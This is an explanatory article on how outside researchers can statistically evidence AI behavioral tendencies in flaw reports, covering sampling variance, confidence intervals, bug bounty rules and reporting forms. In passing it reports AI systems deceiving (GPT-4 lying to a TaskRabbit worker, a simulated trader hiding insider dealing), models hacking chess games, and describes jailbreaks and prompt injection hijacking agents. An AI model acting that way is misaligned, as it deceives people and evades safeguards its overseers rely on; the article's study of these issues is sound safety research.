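# Statistical evidence in outside reports of AI behavioral tendencies

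## Why does one transcript not prove a tendency?

A behavioral tendency of an AI model is how often the model behaves in a given way across a stated set of situations, such as how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests or agrees with a user's false claims. Developers measure some tendencies before release. Outside researchers, who neither work for the developer nor are under contract to it, measure others afterwards, and sometimes they find a model doing something undesirable more often than it should. To get the behavior changed, they have to send the developer evidence, but the kind of evidence usually used in computer security does not work for tendencies.

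A security researcher who finds a fault in a program writes a proof of concept, which is code that triggers the fault. CERT/CC's *Reporter Vulnerability Response Process*, a guide for people who report software faults to vendors, lists a proof of concept among the contents of a good report, along with the exact version affected and a description of the impact. An engineer at the company runs the code and confirms the fault when the program crashes or leaks data. After the repair, the same code no longer triggers the fault.

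Suppose an update raises the rate at which a chatbot agrees with users' false claims from 20% to 30%. Both versions agree in some conversations and correct the user in most, so a transcript in which the chatbot confirms that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon could have come from either. One transcript doesn't show the new rate or the baseline, which is the 20% rate that the researcher compares it against.

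A single transcript still provides some evidence. Agreement is 1.5 times as likely from the changed model as from the old one (30% against 20%), so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had changed should raise that to 60% after seeing one agreement. But this holds only if the researcher tried once and would have reported the answer either way. If the researcher instead tried ten separate false claims and sent in one transcript showing agreement, the probability rises only to about 52%, because the old model would agree at least once in 89% of such sets of ten and the changed model in 97%.

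### Where the mixture of answers comes from

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, or pieces of words, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the same prompt can produce a correction in one run and agreement in the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

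In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much refusals vary between runs. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four small models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that sets the starting point for random sampling). Another language model labeled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so someone who saw only one of those transcripts could have concluded either that the model protects copyright or that it doesn't.

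Even at temperature 0, about 5% to 12% of the prompts changed label across five runs. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding in the graphics chips' arithmetic and partly to inconsistency in the labeling model. The four models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current commercial standards, so the percentages may well differ for larger models.

The choice of prompts also introduces chance. A chatbot with no randomness would still agree with some false claims and correct others, and a researcher can test only a few hundred of the things that users might say. A different few hundred would give a somewhat different rate, which is why the definition includes a "stated set of situations". Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call such tendencies propensities in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They object that the usual summary rates depend on the mix of situations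 in the test and can confuse a tendency with a lack of ability. For example, a chatbot may accept a wrong date for a treaty because it tends to agree with users or because it has the date wrong itself. These problems need different fixes, but a rate of 30% alone doesn't distinguish between them.

### Mistakes that everyone expects

In a flaw report, a researcher gives a developer or a coordinating body a structured account of AI behavior that breaks a stated or implied policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "flaw" broadly, as any conditions or behaviors that allow such a breach, whether or not anyone meant harm and whether or not harm has happened yet. A chatbot that agrees with too many falsehoods therefore has a flaw, even though no attacker is involved and no code is broken.

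Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that, to distinguish a flaw from an ordinary mistake, people should consider a model's mistakes collectively, as part of an unbiased dataset, before they declare an issue. Developers and users already know that a machine-learning model will make mistakes, and they should have ways of living with them, so they learn nothing new from one more.

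Their example is a spam filter. A user who reports that the filter let through one unwanted email has given the vendor, at most, one more example to add to the training data. Even thousands of such emails may not change much, because judging the filter also requires knowing how many emails it handled. A few thousand misses among billions of messages may be the performance the vendor promised, while the same number among ten thousand would be a serious failure.

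In this case, Cattell and colleagues do value a report that describes an easy procedure for getting past the filter. Such a report is close to a traditional proof of concept, and it works because an evader can repeat the procedure at will. Excessive agreement often has no such procedure behind it. Users make ordinary mistakes, and the chatbot agrees with them a bit too often.

They describe a spectrum of incidents. At one end, a single occurrence counts as an issue because a developer cannot accept it "even once". At the other, a problem counts as an issue only when billions of data points are taken together. Where an incident falls has to be judged case by case, and they admit that this judgment can be wrong.

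A reporter can collect enough failures to make a working system look faulty, and a vendor can dismiss a valid report by claiming, based on statistics no outsider can check, that the system is operating within its normal limits. Partly for this reason, Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to settle disputes. They also want developers to write down what a model is for and how well it should perform. Under one of their sample statements, a malware detector should miss no more than 10% of the malicious files in each sufficiently large customer's data. A single missed file would not breach that limit, but a measured miss rate of 25% would.

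However, an error rate can be expected and still be unacceptable. A chatbot that has always endorsed 20% of false medical claims may have a serious problem, even though the problem isn't new. The right comparison is then with a policy or with the rates of comparable models, not with last month's version. If the developer has published no figure for the behavior, the reporter has to supply the comparison.

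### What a single output does prove

When the permitted rate of a behavior is zero, a single genuine instance is enough to show that the rule was broken. Sexual imagery of children is the clearest case. Longpre and colleagues warn that merely possessing or submitting such imagery may be a crime, so the reporter must not follow the usual practice of attaching the evidence.

A single output can prove that a model is able to do something. If a chatbot prints several paragraphs of a newspaper article word for word, a stranger's private data, or a working password without having been given that text, chance is not a plausible explanation. But a single agreement with a false claim does not prove a tendency, because any chatbot will occasionally agree with one.

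It is easy to confuse what a model can do with what it tends to do. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed studies of whether AI models scheme, meaning they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Much of the best-known evidence was anecdotal. In one widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep bots out. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Another study, of a simulated stock trader that concealed insider dealing, was more careful. It presented its single example as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often such deception would occur.

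Some safety researchers reply that anecdotes are a reasonable tool for people who worry about worst cases. Summerfield and colleagues grant that anecdotes can point to a risk, but give the example of a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. The player may be a cheat or may have misjudged one ball, and spectators have to watch more close calls to predict the next one. That seems right for tendencies, but for a developer deciding where to look next, one alarming transcript can still be a good reason to measure how often the behavior occurs.

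### The statistical terms, with a weighted coin

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to treat every test of a language model as an experiment with a margin of error. Reports rarely included even simple confidence intervals at the time, and Miller cited the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a notable exception.

A weighted coin can represent the chatbot, with heads meaning that it agreed with the false claim. The old version's coin lands heads 20% of the time, a rate assumed for simplicity to be known exactly. A researcher who suspects that the update changed this rate tosses the new version's coin 20 times and gets 6 heads, or 30%.

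The *effect size* is how large the shift is. Here the estimate is 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%.

The *standard error* is how much the measured rate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the exercise. With 20 tosses it is about 10 points, as large as the shift, so the shift could easily be due to chance.

A *confidence interval* expresses that variation as a range. For 6 heads in 20, a standard method gives a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%, which includes both the old rate of 20% and a rate of 50%. The "95%" means that if the study were repeated many times under valid assumptions, 95% of the ranges the method produced would contain the true rate. It does not mean that this particular range has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

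The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. If the coin still lands heads 20% of the time, 20 tosses will give 6 or more heads in about one study in five, so the p-value is 0.20. By convention, many researchers take a result seriously only if its p-value is below 0.05, and this one is well above that. The p-value is not the probability that the model stayed the same, because the calculation assumes that it did.

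*Power* is the chance that a study detects a shift of a given size if the shift is real. To get a p-value below 0.05 with 20 tosses, the researcher needs at least 8 heads. A coin that truly lands heads 30% of the time produces that many in only 23% of studies, so the researcher would miss a real 10-point change more than three-quarters of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" from 20 prompts therefore gives almost no information about whether a change of that size exists.

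With 100 tosses and 30 heads, the estimate is still 30%, but the standard error falls below 5 points, the interval narrows to between 22% and 40%, the p-value drops to about 0.01, and power rises to 70%. That is respectable evidence about a coin. AI outputs are harder to judge because the baseline is usually an estimate with its own error, and similar prompts do not count as separate tosses.

A small p-value does not make a shift important. Over 100,000 tosses, a move from 20% to 20.5% would give a p-value far below 0.001, but hardly any user would notice it. For this reason, Greenland and colleagues put the size of an effect and the uncertainty around it ahead of whether it is labeled "significant" or "not significant". People also seem to make fewer mistakes when they see results as estimates with intervals rather than as significance tests, according to the review *Inferences of p-values,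 statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, although many are still too confident that the interval contains the true value.

### What a report of a tendency has to establish

McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) concluded in *To Err is AI*, from a bug bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference, that a flaw report is a scientific argument. To show a tendency, that argument needs a rate, a comparison, reliable labels and an honest account of the search.

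The rate should be reported with the number of outputs, the set of situations and an interval. It also needs a comparison other than perfect behaviour, because chance alone will make any model lapse now and then. As Summerfield and colleagues write, "Perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis". The comparison is also noisy. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of analysis, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

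The reported rate of a behavior depends on what researchers count as that behavior. In a study of models playing chess against a strong engine, the researchers counted both attempts to rewrite the board and unexpected moves as hacking. They included unexpected moves because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. Under the narrower definition, OpenAI's o3 hacked in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, so a claim that both models "often" hack depends heavily on which behaviors are counted.

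The account of the search covers everything the researcher tried, including the prompts on which the model behaved well. Summerfield and colleagues warn against selective reporting with an example from the 1970s, when researchers who taught sign language to apes filled their reports with the most impressive moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented and counted every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it, and that Nim's famous sixteen-sign sentence was a string of repeated demands for an orange.

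## What evidence do existing reporting channels ask for?

At the DEF CON bug bounty in August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI asked outsiders for statistical evidence of flaws in OLMo, its openly published language model. Over two days in Las Vegas, 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 from a prize pool of $10,000. At first, few of them knew how to assemble a body of evidence, and many sent in single examples.

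### What counted as evidence at DEF CON

McGregor and colleagues, who helped run the event, write that the organizers opened it by jokingly telling the hackers they would find nothing. The organizers had deliberately filled OLMo's model card, the document that describes a model's purpose and performance, with claims that no model could live up to. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and a second model called WildGuard filtered out harmful requests and answers. Participants needed claims like these to argue against, because they couldn't have learned from benchmark scores alone how the developer expected the model to behave.

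A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes graded reports on significance (whether the problem was important), evidence (whether the data supported the claim) and consistency (whether the behavior violated the documentation). It began with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed them. The panel returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. The most common reason for rejection was that a participant had sent a proof of concept for a well-known type of failure.

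One participant, a security engineer, sent a series of jailbreaks, which are prompts that hide the user's harmful purpose to get past a model's safeguards. Each was a single prompt that had produced a single harmful answer. The panel rejected them because the failures could have come from either a systematic problem or the way the engineer picked the prompts.

The engineer was frustrated, and during the first day the panel split the bounty into two tiers: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. This gave people a sense of progress, but it also made jailbreaks worth mass-producing, because someone with one good trick could collect $50 for each variation on it. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required anyone submitting them to show a more general failure.

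The engineer didn't like this either, but after several conversations with the panel he produced more systematic demonstrations. He won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

The published account gives no minimum number of outputs and no required level of confidence for a "systematic" failure. The panel worked out with each participant what evidence would be enough, in person and through written feedback, and McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without these conversations. A company that receives reports through a web form can't easily do the same, so it would have to write down its standard.

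The changes under consideration were also easy to make, because the panel was deciding how to amend OLMo's documentation, not whether to retrain the model. A second participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card's broad claims implied that OLMo could be used for legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel amended the card to exclude that use. This was sensible, but a developer might reasonably want stronger evidence before changing a model than before adding a disclaimer.

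### Complete logs, but no labels

The event's software stored every prompt and output, so if a participant saw 12 failures in 300 attempts and submitted only those 12, the panel could still look at all 300. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the participant's own data. McGregor and colleagues write that a commercial program should bar people who submit such reports.

The log covered only what people ran on the event's platform. Anyone can download OLMo, so a participant could in principle have searched for failures on a private copy and entered only the successful prompts into the official system. This is harder with a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can record what a researcher tries if the researcher uses a single declared account.

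A log also can't be used to calculate a failure rate until someone has decided which outputs count as failures. None of the event's interfaces let participants label outputs, for example as safe or unsafe. Participants had to describe their classifications in the free text of the report, where the panel could not easily check them against the outputs. The event had some automated scoring, but it "proved more confusing than useful". McGregor and colleagues call a tool for labeling outputs by hand the most powerful addition a future event could make.

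While processing reports, the panel also discovered that the event's setup was more permissive than it had expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software sent it back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal, so OLMo could still comply. The participants could not have known this. Any failure rate they measured therefore applied to that combination of OLMo, WildGuard and the software between them, and a different setup of the same two models could have produced a different rate. Anyone who tests a commercial chatbot has the same problem, since companies also add filters and instructions that outsiders can't see.

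### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. One category covers agents, AI systems that browse the web, send messages and take other actions for a user. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it will read (prompt injection), and the agent may then leak the user's private data or do something harmful. To qualify for this category, the behavior "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time".

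The rule covers only this category. OpenAI's announcement sets no percentage for the others, which include agents taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways of evading account bans. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must indicate "plausible and material harm".

The announcement also doesn't say how many attempts a researcher should make. Suppose an attack works in 7 attempts out of 10. The measured rate of 70% is well above the 50% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for rates. The true rate could easily be below the threshold. An attack that works exactly half the time would succeed at least 7 times in about 17% of 10-attempt experiments.

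A stricter reading of the rule would require the researcher to reject the possibility that the true rate is 50% or less. At the usual 5% level, a one-sided test (one that looks only for rates above 50%) requires at least 9 successes in 10 attempts. An attack that works half the time would succeed at least 8 times in 5.5% of experiments, just over the 5% limit, and at least 9 times in 1.1%.

Nine successes in ten attempts is a hard standard to meet. An attack with a true success rate of 70% would reach it in only 15% of experiments, so most researchers with a valid finding like this would fall short. The required share falls with more attempts, to 15 out of 20 or 59 out of 100. Under the most lenient reading, 5 successes in 10 would be enough, but an attack with a true success rate of only 40% would then pass in 37% of experiments.

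OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for choosing 50%, but one practical advantage is that an engineer can check such a report quickly. If an attack works half the time, the engineer has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once in five attempts. At a 6% success rate, it would take 49 attempts to have a 95% chance.

### Why a threshold cannot capture a shift

Suppose a chatbot encourages users to stop taking prescribed medicine in 2% of the conversations where the subject comes up, and an update raises the rate to 6%. Per million such conversations, that is 40,000 more people getting dangerous advice. But the behavior is still far from 50% reproducible. A researcher who ran ten of these conversations after the update would have a 54% chance of seeing no bad advice, and only about a 1 in 6,600 chance of seeing it five or more times.

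Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A 5% threshold would include the updated chatbot, but it would also include one that had always given bad advice 6% of the time and exclude one whose rate rose from 0.5% to 3%. The rule has no baseline, so it can't be used to distinguish a change from a long-standing rate. It was designed for repeatable attacks, where no baseline is needed.

The comparison can still be highly reproducible. If a researcher tested each version in 500 independent conversations, the new version would give more bad advice than the old one in over 99% of repetitions of the whole study. A developer that wanted to accept reports about tendencies could still require reproducibility, but apply it to the measured difference instead of individual outputs.

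### The objection that the bar is too high

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement "far too high of a burden". It argues that a terrorist group trying to develop a weapon would need only one successful jailbreak if the model were capable enough to help. It proposes a much lower threshold, or perhaps accepting a single case.

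The post treats the rule as if it applied to every submission, and its main example, a jailbreak, is outside the program's scope whatever its success rate. But its argument also works for the category the rule does cover, because OpenAI seems to have good reason to want reports of attacks that succeed only 10% of the time. Such an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. If an attacker plants instructions on a popular web page, every visiting agent is a new attempt, so the attack would hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read the page.

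If a program accepted a single bad answer as evidence of a tendency and paid for each one, it would attract the flood of single examples that the DEF CON panel had to stop.

OpenAI may also be more flexible in practice than the 50% figure suggests. The post quotes program terms under which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result is not a "one-off fluke". That principle is reasonable and could in theory cover a rate of 10%. But the quoted terms don't specify what would rule out a fluke, so the researcher has to guess how many attempts to include.

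When the post's author looked, the program listed six rewarded vulnerabilities, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks these numbers are low most likely because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also considers low awareness of the program and a wish to keep payouts down. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without published information on which reports OpenAI rejected and why. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* makes the broader complaint that developers grade outside reports by opaque rubrics, and proposes that they publish the ones they use to judge the severity of jailbreaks.

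### Other terms that exclude tendencies

Even without the 50% rule, a report of a shifted tendency would probably not earn a reward from the Safety Bug Bounty. At the program's launch, ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reported that a qualifying issue must be consistently reproducible, fixable through a clear set of steps, and something an attacker can abuse to cause material harm. OpenAI also said that it could not reward "requests for general product improvements". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported a maximum reward of $7,500 for high-severity, consistently reproducible issues.

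A report of excessive agreement involves no attacker, and an outside researcher usually can't offer a clear fix because the cause may lie in training data or feedback that only the developer can see. OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case, but it asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps" in those cases too.

OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities. In its rules as of November 2025, OpenAI said that model safety issues do not fit well in a bug bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It sent researchers to a feedback form on model behavior instead, with no reward. OpenAI also gave legal protection to good-faith research on model issues and said it might, in very limited cases, reward academic research on model safety, which researchers could submit as a paper. A paper probably suits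 a carefully measured shift in model behavior better than a bug report does, but it takes much longer to write.

The incentives for conventional security work have continued to grow. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its Security program and added a bonus for high-quality reports with a reliable proof of concept.

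OpenAI pays for one kind of finding about model behavior that involves more than a single prompt. Its biology bounty rewards a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one technique that consistently defeats the model's safeguards on dangerous biological questions. An earlier round, described in the Effective Altruism Forum post, required the jailbreak to work on all five questions in a fixed set. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reported that the company later made the program permanent and doubled the top reward. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. A fixed set of questions is a step toward measuring behavior across situations, but the bounty tests whether an attacker can make the model fail, so it provides no evidence about how the model treats ordinary users.

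### What FLARE-AI collects

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build a single form for all these kinds of reports. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, run by developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents, and found that they had little in common. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also showed early prototypes of the FLARE-AI form to 49 experts from 32 organizations and changed the design in response.

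The survey covered four forms run by developers. Three, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted only vulnerability reports, and the fourth, also from OpenAI, was for safety incidents. If a researcher has measured a worrying shift in a model's behavior but knows of no attack or victim, the finding does not clearly fit any of the four.

Longpre and colleagues compared the forms against a checklist of nearly 30 kinds of information, including how widespread or frequent a problem is, what the system was supposed to do, and how to replicate the issue reliably. The checklist has no separate entry for the number of outputs tested, the baseline rate or the scoring method. The researchers also found that most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave other details to free text. Developers told them that they also need the version and the means of access, such as a website or a programming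 interface. The version is essential in a report that an update changed a model's behavior.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presented FLARE-AI as a working demo in July. A reporter can download the finished report or choose where to send it, although at that stage only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. The form has up to 30 fields, of which the paper lists six as required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and the time.

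The paper lists "statistical validation metrics" as an optional item, without specifying which metrics. Its sample report, which describes how a researcher extracted part of the internal weights of two OpenAI models, doesn't use this item. The report's only measure of accuracy, a mean squared error, appears in the free-text description, and its entry for prevalence is "uncommon".

That word may be good enough for a security flaw, but it would fit a rate of 2% and a rate of 6% equally well, so a reporter could use the same word even after the problem tripled. It also describes the frequency at only one time, and showing a shift requires two rates.

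The severity ratings are more helpful. In the consultation, academic researchers pointed out that sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and subtle misinformation may look minor for one person but be serious across society. Longpre and colleagues therefore replaced a single severity scale with separate ratings for individual and societal harm, though the sample report still shows only one value. With two ratings, a researcher can report that a 10-point rise in agreement with false claims does little harm in a typical conversation but a lot across millions of them.

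On the form the paper describes, that researcher would first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual imagery of children. If all three answers are no, the report is presumably a "hazard", one of the form's four types, and the researcher can continue without having to make up an attacker. The researcher can then name the product and version, describe the shift from 20% to 30% in free text, give steps to reproduce it, and attach the prompts and outputs as files with an explanation of each. Session identifiers can help the developer find the original conversations in its logs.

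The paper describes no dedicated fields for the earlier version's rate, the number of outputs from each version, the confidence interval, the labeling method or the number of other behaviors the researcher tested first. A careful researcher will include all of this in the description or the attached files. But a report with only two transcripts and the word "common" would also meet the form's requirements, and a developer sorting reports by severity and prevalence would have to open both reports to tell them apart.

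## How many outputs does it take to establish a rate?

A researcher who wants to use a more exact term than "common" in a flaw report needs a measured rate and a range around it. The simplest case has one model, one behavior and unrelated prompts, with one output for each prompt. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 50 unrelated questions about prescribed medicines, and three of the answers encourage the user to stop taking a medicine. The measured rate is 6%, but the true rate, which the researcher would get from an unlimited supply of similar questions, could be quite different.

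### The usual formula

Most published error bars for language models come from one formula. If a share p of n outputs shows the behavior, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here, with a rate of 6% in 50 outputs, that is √(0.06 × 0.94/50), or about 3.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate, because about 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its middle. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that averages of many independent measurements roughly follow a bell curve across repeated studies.

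For 3 failures in 50, this gives an interval from −0.6% to 12.6%, although a rate can't be negative. With no failures in 50, the measured rate is 0, which makes the standard error 0 and the interval 0% to 0%. Taken literally, that interval means the chatbot never gives the dangerous advice, but a chatbot that gives it 5% of the time would still have no failures in about 8% of 50-question studies.

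The formula fails because it uses the measured rate to estimate the noise. When luck makes the measured rate too low, the standard error is too low as well, so the interval is both misplaced and too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed the usual intervals for models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

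### Three better intervals for the same 50 outputs

The *Wilson interval* still uses the bell curve but calculates the noise differently. For each candidate true rate, it uses the standard error expected from a model with that rate, and it includes the candidate if the measured 6% is within 1.96 standard errors of the candidate. A candidate of 15% has a standard error of 5.0 points, so measured rates down to 5.1% would be unsurprising, and the interval includes 15%. For a candidate of 17%, any measured rate below 6.6% would be surprising, so the interval excludes 17%.

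Nobody has to try the candidates one by one, because the limits solve a quadratic equation. With x failures in n outputs and z = 1.96:

- The middle of the interval is (x + z²/2)/(n + z²). Here that is (3 + 1.92)/(50 + 3.84), or 9.14%.
- The distance to each end is z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4). Here that is 1.96/53.84 × √(2.82 + 0.96), or 7.08 points.

The interval therefore runs from 2.1% to 16.2%. Its midpoint is above the measured 6% because there is more room for the true rate to be higher than lower.

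The *exact interval*, also called Clopper–Pearson after its inventors, uses the probabilities of the counts themselves instead of the bell curve. Its upper limit is 16.5%, the true rate at which a researcher would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer failures in 50. Its lower limit is 1.3%, the rate at which three or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. Over many studies, at least 95% of exact intervals contain the true rate, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee makes the intervals wider. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the method "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on the 95% guarantee.

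The *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a description of how plausible each true rate was before the test. A common prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Under the standard beta-binomial model, x failures and n − x other outputs turn this flat prior into a curve called Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), here Beta(4, 48). Cutting 2.5% of the area off each end leaves a range of 2.2% to 16.2%. A researcher who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being in this range, a statement that an ordinary confidence interval does not justify.

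| Method | 3 failures in 50 | 0 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | −0.6% to 12.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2.1% to 16.2% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 2.2% to 16.2% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

The three alternatives give nearly the same results, so a reporter gains little by picking the most favorable one. The Bayesian one requires a prior, which people may dispute if, for example, a developer is confident that failures are rare and the researcher suspects that they are not. Bowyer and colleagues use the flat prior so that the test results alone determine the error bars. When they simulated models whose true rates clustered around 17% or 83%, the flat prior made the intervals too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as the samples grew.

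Wilson is a sensible default for a flaw report, and free software such as the Python library SciPy computes it in one line. The exact interval is wider, but it is the better choice when an accusation rests on one or two failures. For 1 failure in 100, the Wilson interval starts at 0.18% and the exact one at 0.03%. Brown and colleagues show that if the true rate is just below that Wilson limit, only about 84% of Wilson intervals contain it. A developer could fairly object to the claim that the rate is "at least 0.18%", but would have a harder time objecting to the exact limit.

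### How often the usual interval misses

To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true rates. They drew 100 rates at random from between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 outputs), making 80,000 sets, and then repeated the simulation five times. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

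At 100 outputs, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Their coverage was further from 95% in the smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the measured results, also contained the true rate less often than they should have. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at all four sample sizes.

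Bowyer and colleagues call this "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems strong for a gap of 2.5 points. However, their design probably understates the problem for flaw reports, because many of the behaviors that worry people are rare. They drew true rates evenly from the whole range, so only about one in twenty was below 5%. If the true rate is 2%, 36% of 50-output studies will find no failures, and in all of them the usual interval will shrink to zero width and miss the true rate.

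Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations that included more extreme rates, with 7 of the 12 true rates within 10 points of 0% or 100%. The usual interval's average coverage was 69% at 15 outputs, 80% at 30, 88% at 50 and 91% at 100. Its coverage fell to 17% in the worst combination of rate and sample size. The Wilson interval's average coverage stayed between 94% and 96% at all these sizes, and its coverage was at least 90% in every combination. Arawjo recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 outputs.

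The usual formula did better when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, probably because fewer of those benchmarks had rates near the extremes. Its coverage rose from 85% at 15 outputs to 95% at 100. So the formula may be adequate at 100 outputs if the behavior is neither rare nor nearly universal, but a researcher who doesn't yet know how common the behavior is can't assume that condition holds.

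### Does a large sample make the usual formula safe?

Miller, who called for error bars before these simulations, recommends the usual standard error and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases, because the central limit theorem applies when a test has many questions. Miller also suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, a figure from a calculation about comparing two models.

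With 1,000 outputs, the choice of formula rarely matters. For 200 failures, the usual interval is 17.5% to 22.5% and the Wilson interval is 17.6% to 22.6%. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual method works for tests with thousands of examples. Their title warns against it for "fewer than a few hundred", but they tested nothing above 100. They deliberately avoid naming a cutoff because whether a sample is large enough depends too much on the context. The warning applies to many outside researchers, who will be working with a few hundred outputs or fewer.

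For rare behaviors, even several hundred outputs can be too few. Brown and colleagues calculated how often the usual interval contains the true rate when that rate is 0.5%. This coverage climbs slowly as the sample grows, reaching 94.5% at 591 outputs, and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the upper limit for a study with exactly one failure falls from 0.5006% to 0.4997%, so the interval no longer includes the true rate. About 15% of studies of this size find exactly one failure, which accounts for the size of the drop.

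Textbooks often say that the usual formula is safe if the expected numbers of failures and non-failures are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues found that this doesn't guarantee good coverage. If the true rate is 50%, a sample of 40 outputs meets the condition, with 20 expected on each side, but coverage is only 91.9%, compared with 95.1% for a sample of 17.

They do offer a simple fix for samples above 40, which is to add two failures and two non-failures to the results before applying the usual formula. For example, 3 failures in 50 becomes 5 in 54, which gives an interval of 1.5% to 17.0%. This is close to the intervals from the other methods, and a reader can check it on a calculator.

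### When nothing goes wrong

Researchers often see no failures, and medicine has a rule of thumb for that case, called the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

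If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the highest rate that would produce no events at least 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. For 50 outputs, this approximation gives 6%, and the exact solution is 5.8%. The approximation is good above about 30 cases and a little too high below that.

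Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or even 12%, depending on the series. They warned that recommending an operation based on one such series was premature or even irresponsible.

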